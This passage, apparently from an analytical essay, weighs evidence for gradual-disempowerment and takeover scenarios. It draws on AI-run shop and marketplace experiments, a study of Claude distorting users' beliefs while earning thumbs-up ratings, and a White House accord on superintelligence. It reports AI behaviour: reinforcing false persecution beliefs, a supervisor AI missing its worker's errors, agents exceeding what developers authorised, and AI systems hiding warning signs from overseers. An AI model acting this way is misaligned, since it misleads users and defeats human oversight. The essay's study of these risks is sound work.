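The details fit AI better than some other explanations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of the research, puts the gap a year earlier at 15 per cent. The gap seems to come mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers do the tasks themselves. Young people have lost ground in jobs that depend on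 knowledge from textbooks, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on what people learn through practice, such as which client requests will cause trouble.

When the first version appeared in 2025, economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates rather than AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for remote work. They also list findings that count against them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

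Even if AI caused the entire drop in hiring of junior programmers, that would be little evidence that humans are losing power. Companies might also hire fewer of them in a good future, where young people would train for other work or live partly on money raised by taxing AI.

Labour's share of national income would test the argument about bargaining power more directly, but it would show the effect late. Suppose the affected group earns 1 per cent of all wages, wages make up 60 per cent of national income, and the group's earnings fall by 19 per cent while everything else stays the same. Labour's share then falls by about 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't measure labour's share from ADP's records, because they track only employment and base pay, excluding bonuses and pay in shares, and have no figures for profits.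 They find that companies have so far adjusted how many young people they employ rather than how much they pay them.

Kulveit and colleagues also wanted to know what share of income goes to AI rather than to workers or other capital. National accounts put the profits of a data centre and of a warehouse together under capital. To separate AI's share, statisticians would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from its AI, which the company itself may not know.

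### Machines that run shops and bargain

Critch's companies need AI that can run a business and trade with other AI. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested the first ability by letting a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run small shops in its offices. Claudius lost money at first. In a second phase, it ran on newer models, with better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared.

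Cash, the chief executive, may not deserve the credit. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop more per item than discounts. When Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model. A simple rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped much more than Cash did.

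The experiment is a small example of a problem in both Christiano's story and AI 2027, where AI systems supervise one another. Suppose a worker and a supervisor each miss 10 per cent of a certain kind of mistake. If their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the mistakes get past both. If they miss the same mistakes, 10 per cent get past both, and the supervisor catches nothing the worker missed, even though the work appears to have been checked.

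Staff also found Claudius easy to fool. It was ready to sign a kind of onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids. It tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and it announced that an employee had become chief executive after a vote to choose a name. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, since it behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius was nothing like the ruthless companies in Critch's story, but the changes Anthropic made to raise profits also made it less generous, as Critch would expect competition to do. The experiment involved a few office shops, people had to approve purchases, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

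In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The agents can search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The best models got customers close to the best possible results only when the search tool worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew.

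All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. An agent looking for empanadas and free parking might order from the first restaurant to reply, even if a better one would have answered a few seconds later. In such a market, a business that waited for a person to approve each offer would sell almost nothing.

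Critch predicted that automated companies would prefer fast partners, and the simulation shows one way this could happen. But in his story speed makes companies more productive, whereas the buyers in the simulation are making a mistake that costs their customers money, which gives developers a reason to correct it. The simulation also used invented customers and businesses, so it can't show whether slow companies are losing real orders.

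In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* had AI agents trade real goods. Claude asked employees in San Francisco what they wanted to sell and buy, and gave each person's agent $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and agreed on prices. They made 186 deals, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that there were 69 participants and more than 500 listings, with a total value of just over $4,000, and that Anthropic ran four versions of the market.

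In an Anthropic marketplace experiment, some agents used a stronger model, Opus, and others a weaker one, Haiku. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with Opus got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average deal was about $22, so each difference was more than a tenth of the price. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

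This can happen without misaligned AI. Every agent was bargaining for its owner, and the owners of better agents gained at the expense of the others. If rich people and large companies always had the best agents, wealth could keep moving towards them through trades that everyone considered fair. One week of swapping used belongings among colleagues can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and many shops charge everyone the same price, which leaves agents no price to bargain over.

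None of these experiments comes near a closed production web. People owned the goods, set the agents' tasks and received what the agents bought.

### What people hand over in conversation

A person can also give up judgement to AI in private, one conversation at a time. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic worked with David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had both helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those in which the AI might give users a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions.

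Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of them, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting him. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

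The researchers could rarely tell whether anyone had come to harm, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. In a few conversations, however, users provided evidence of actual harm. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship.

User ratings of these conversations bear directly on Christiano's story. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which a user regretted an action got one less often than average, but those in which a user had apparently come to believe something false were again rated above average. Users therefore rated harmful conversations above average unless they noticed the harm.

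Training an AI only to earn a thumbs up could encourage it to mislead people. To test how much ordinary training does this, researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers that this particular model scored highest didn't reduce the share of harmful answers, or raise it much.

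The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. The rise may reflect changes in who leaves ratings more than changes in how Claude behaves. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations, 500 of them because Claude made a plain mistake, and 20 of the conversations are harmful. If better models cut the mistakes to 100, only 600 people leave a rating, and the same 20 harmful conversations make up 3.3 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent. The researchers considered shifts of this kind and couldn't name a single cause.

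The researchers also relied on one company's model to judge its own conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale, where "moderate" counts as close to "severe". They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone who became more dependent over months.

The damage the researchers studied differs from the loss of control in these stories. A well-informed citizen who makes all her own decisions can still live under a government that ignores her. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires institutions to stop depending on people, which the researchers acknowledge could happen whether or not chatbots mislead anyone. The study is better evidence for Christiano's mechanism, in which people approve of things that don't benefit them, than for his prediction that whole societies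 will be unable to correct the problem.

### Who commands the strongest AI

By early October 2026, nothing like the forced merger in AI 2027 had happened. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Gizmodo reported that Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

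The companies remain separate, and each still controls its own models. A board committee could make it harder for a chief executive to give an AI secret loyalties, if the committee's members understand the training and are willing to oppose him. But the committee answers to the company, and a company that found the accord inconvenient could leave it.

The accord is weak evidence, because governments and companies would probably sign something similar in either a good future or a bad one. In a good future it might be the first step towards enforceable rules, and in a bad one it might reassure the public while a few people gained control. It would be more informative to know who can change a model's instructions without telling anyone else, and whether the auditor can publish what it finds. If one official or executive could make such changes secretly and the auditor had to keep quiet, the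 resemblance to AI 2027 would be much closer.

In 2026, AI agents also went beyond what their developers had authorised, which challenges the assumption in the more hopeful half of AI 2027 that alignment succeeds.

### Signs that would tell more

Most of the weak signs have a stronger version, usually one in which people try to correct something and fail. This is a stronger sign because in a good future they would normally succeed.

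| Weak sign | Stronger sign | How people could check |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses more AI | It finds that the AI is harming its owners and can't afford to stop | Regular trials of running without the system |
| AI reviews more of AI's work | People find serious errors that it missed, and the company still cuts human review | Human checks of a random sample |
| Official figures improve | Independent surveys of the same problem get worse | Surveys that affect nobody's budget or pay |
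| Automated companies trade more with one another | Less and less of what they make reaches people, and owners can't get their money out | Tables of trade between industries, and dividend records |
| Fewer young people find office jobs | Voters choose to protect people without jobs, and the government can't or won't do it | Comparing election promises with budgets |
| Governments and AI companies work together | A small group can secretly decide whom the AI obeys | Published training records and auditors who may speak freely |

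The third sign has come closest to appearing. In one company's chatbot, thumbs-up ratings rose where users had apparently come to believe something false. This happened on a small scale, and the company published the result and could change the chatbot's training. In the bad future, people would find the same gap between the measure and the truth in crime figures, company accounts or election campaigns, and their attempts to close it would keep failing.

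The first and second signs are the cheapest for companies to test. The software company that He and colleagues studied could ask experienced engineers to check 500 randomly chosen changes that only AI had approved. If they found few serious errors, the fall in human review would look like a sensible saving. If they found many, the more important evidence would be whether the company then restored human review. Critch predicts that it would want to but would decide against it for fear of falling behind.

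Even the stronger signs depend on somebody being able to see them. In the earlier example, a strong sign had a 0.6 probability of appearing in the bad future and a 0.1 probability in the good one, and its absence would lower the estimate from 20 to 10 per cent. Now suppose that in the bad future AI systems or officials hide the sign three times out of four. The probability that people see it there falls to 0.15, and if they see nothing, the estimate is

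(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 19%

A check that finds no problems then gives almost no reassurance. The random code checks and independent surveys would have to start while the people running them can still get the evidence without relying on the systems they are checking.
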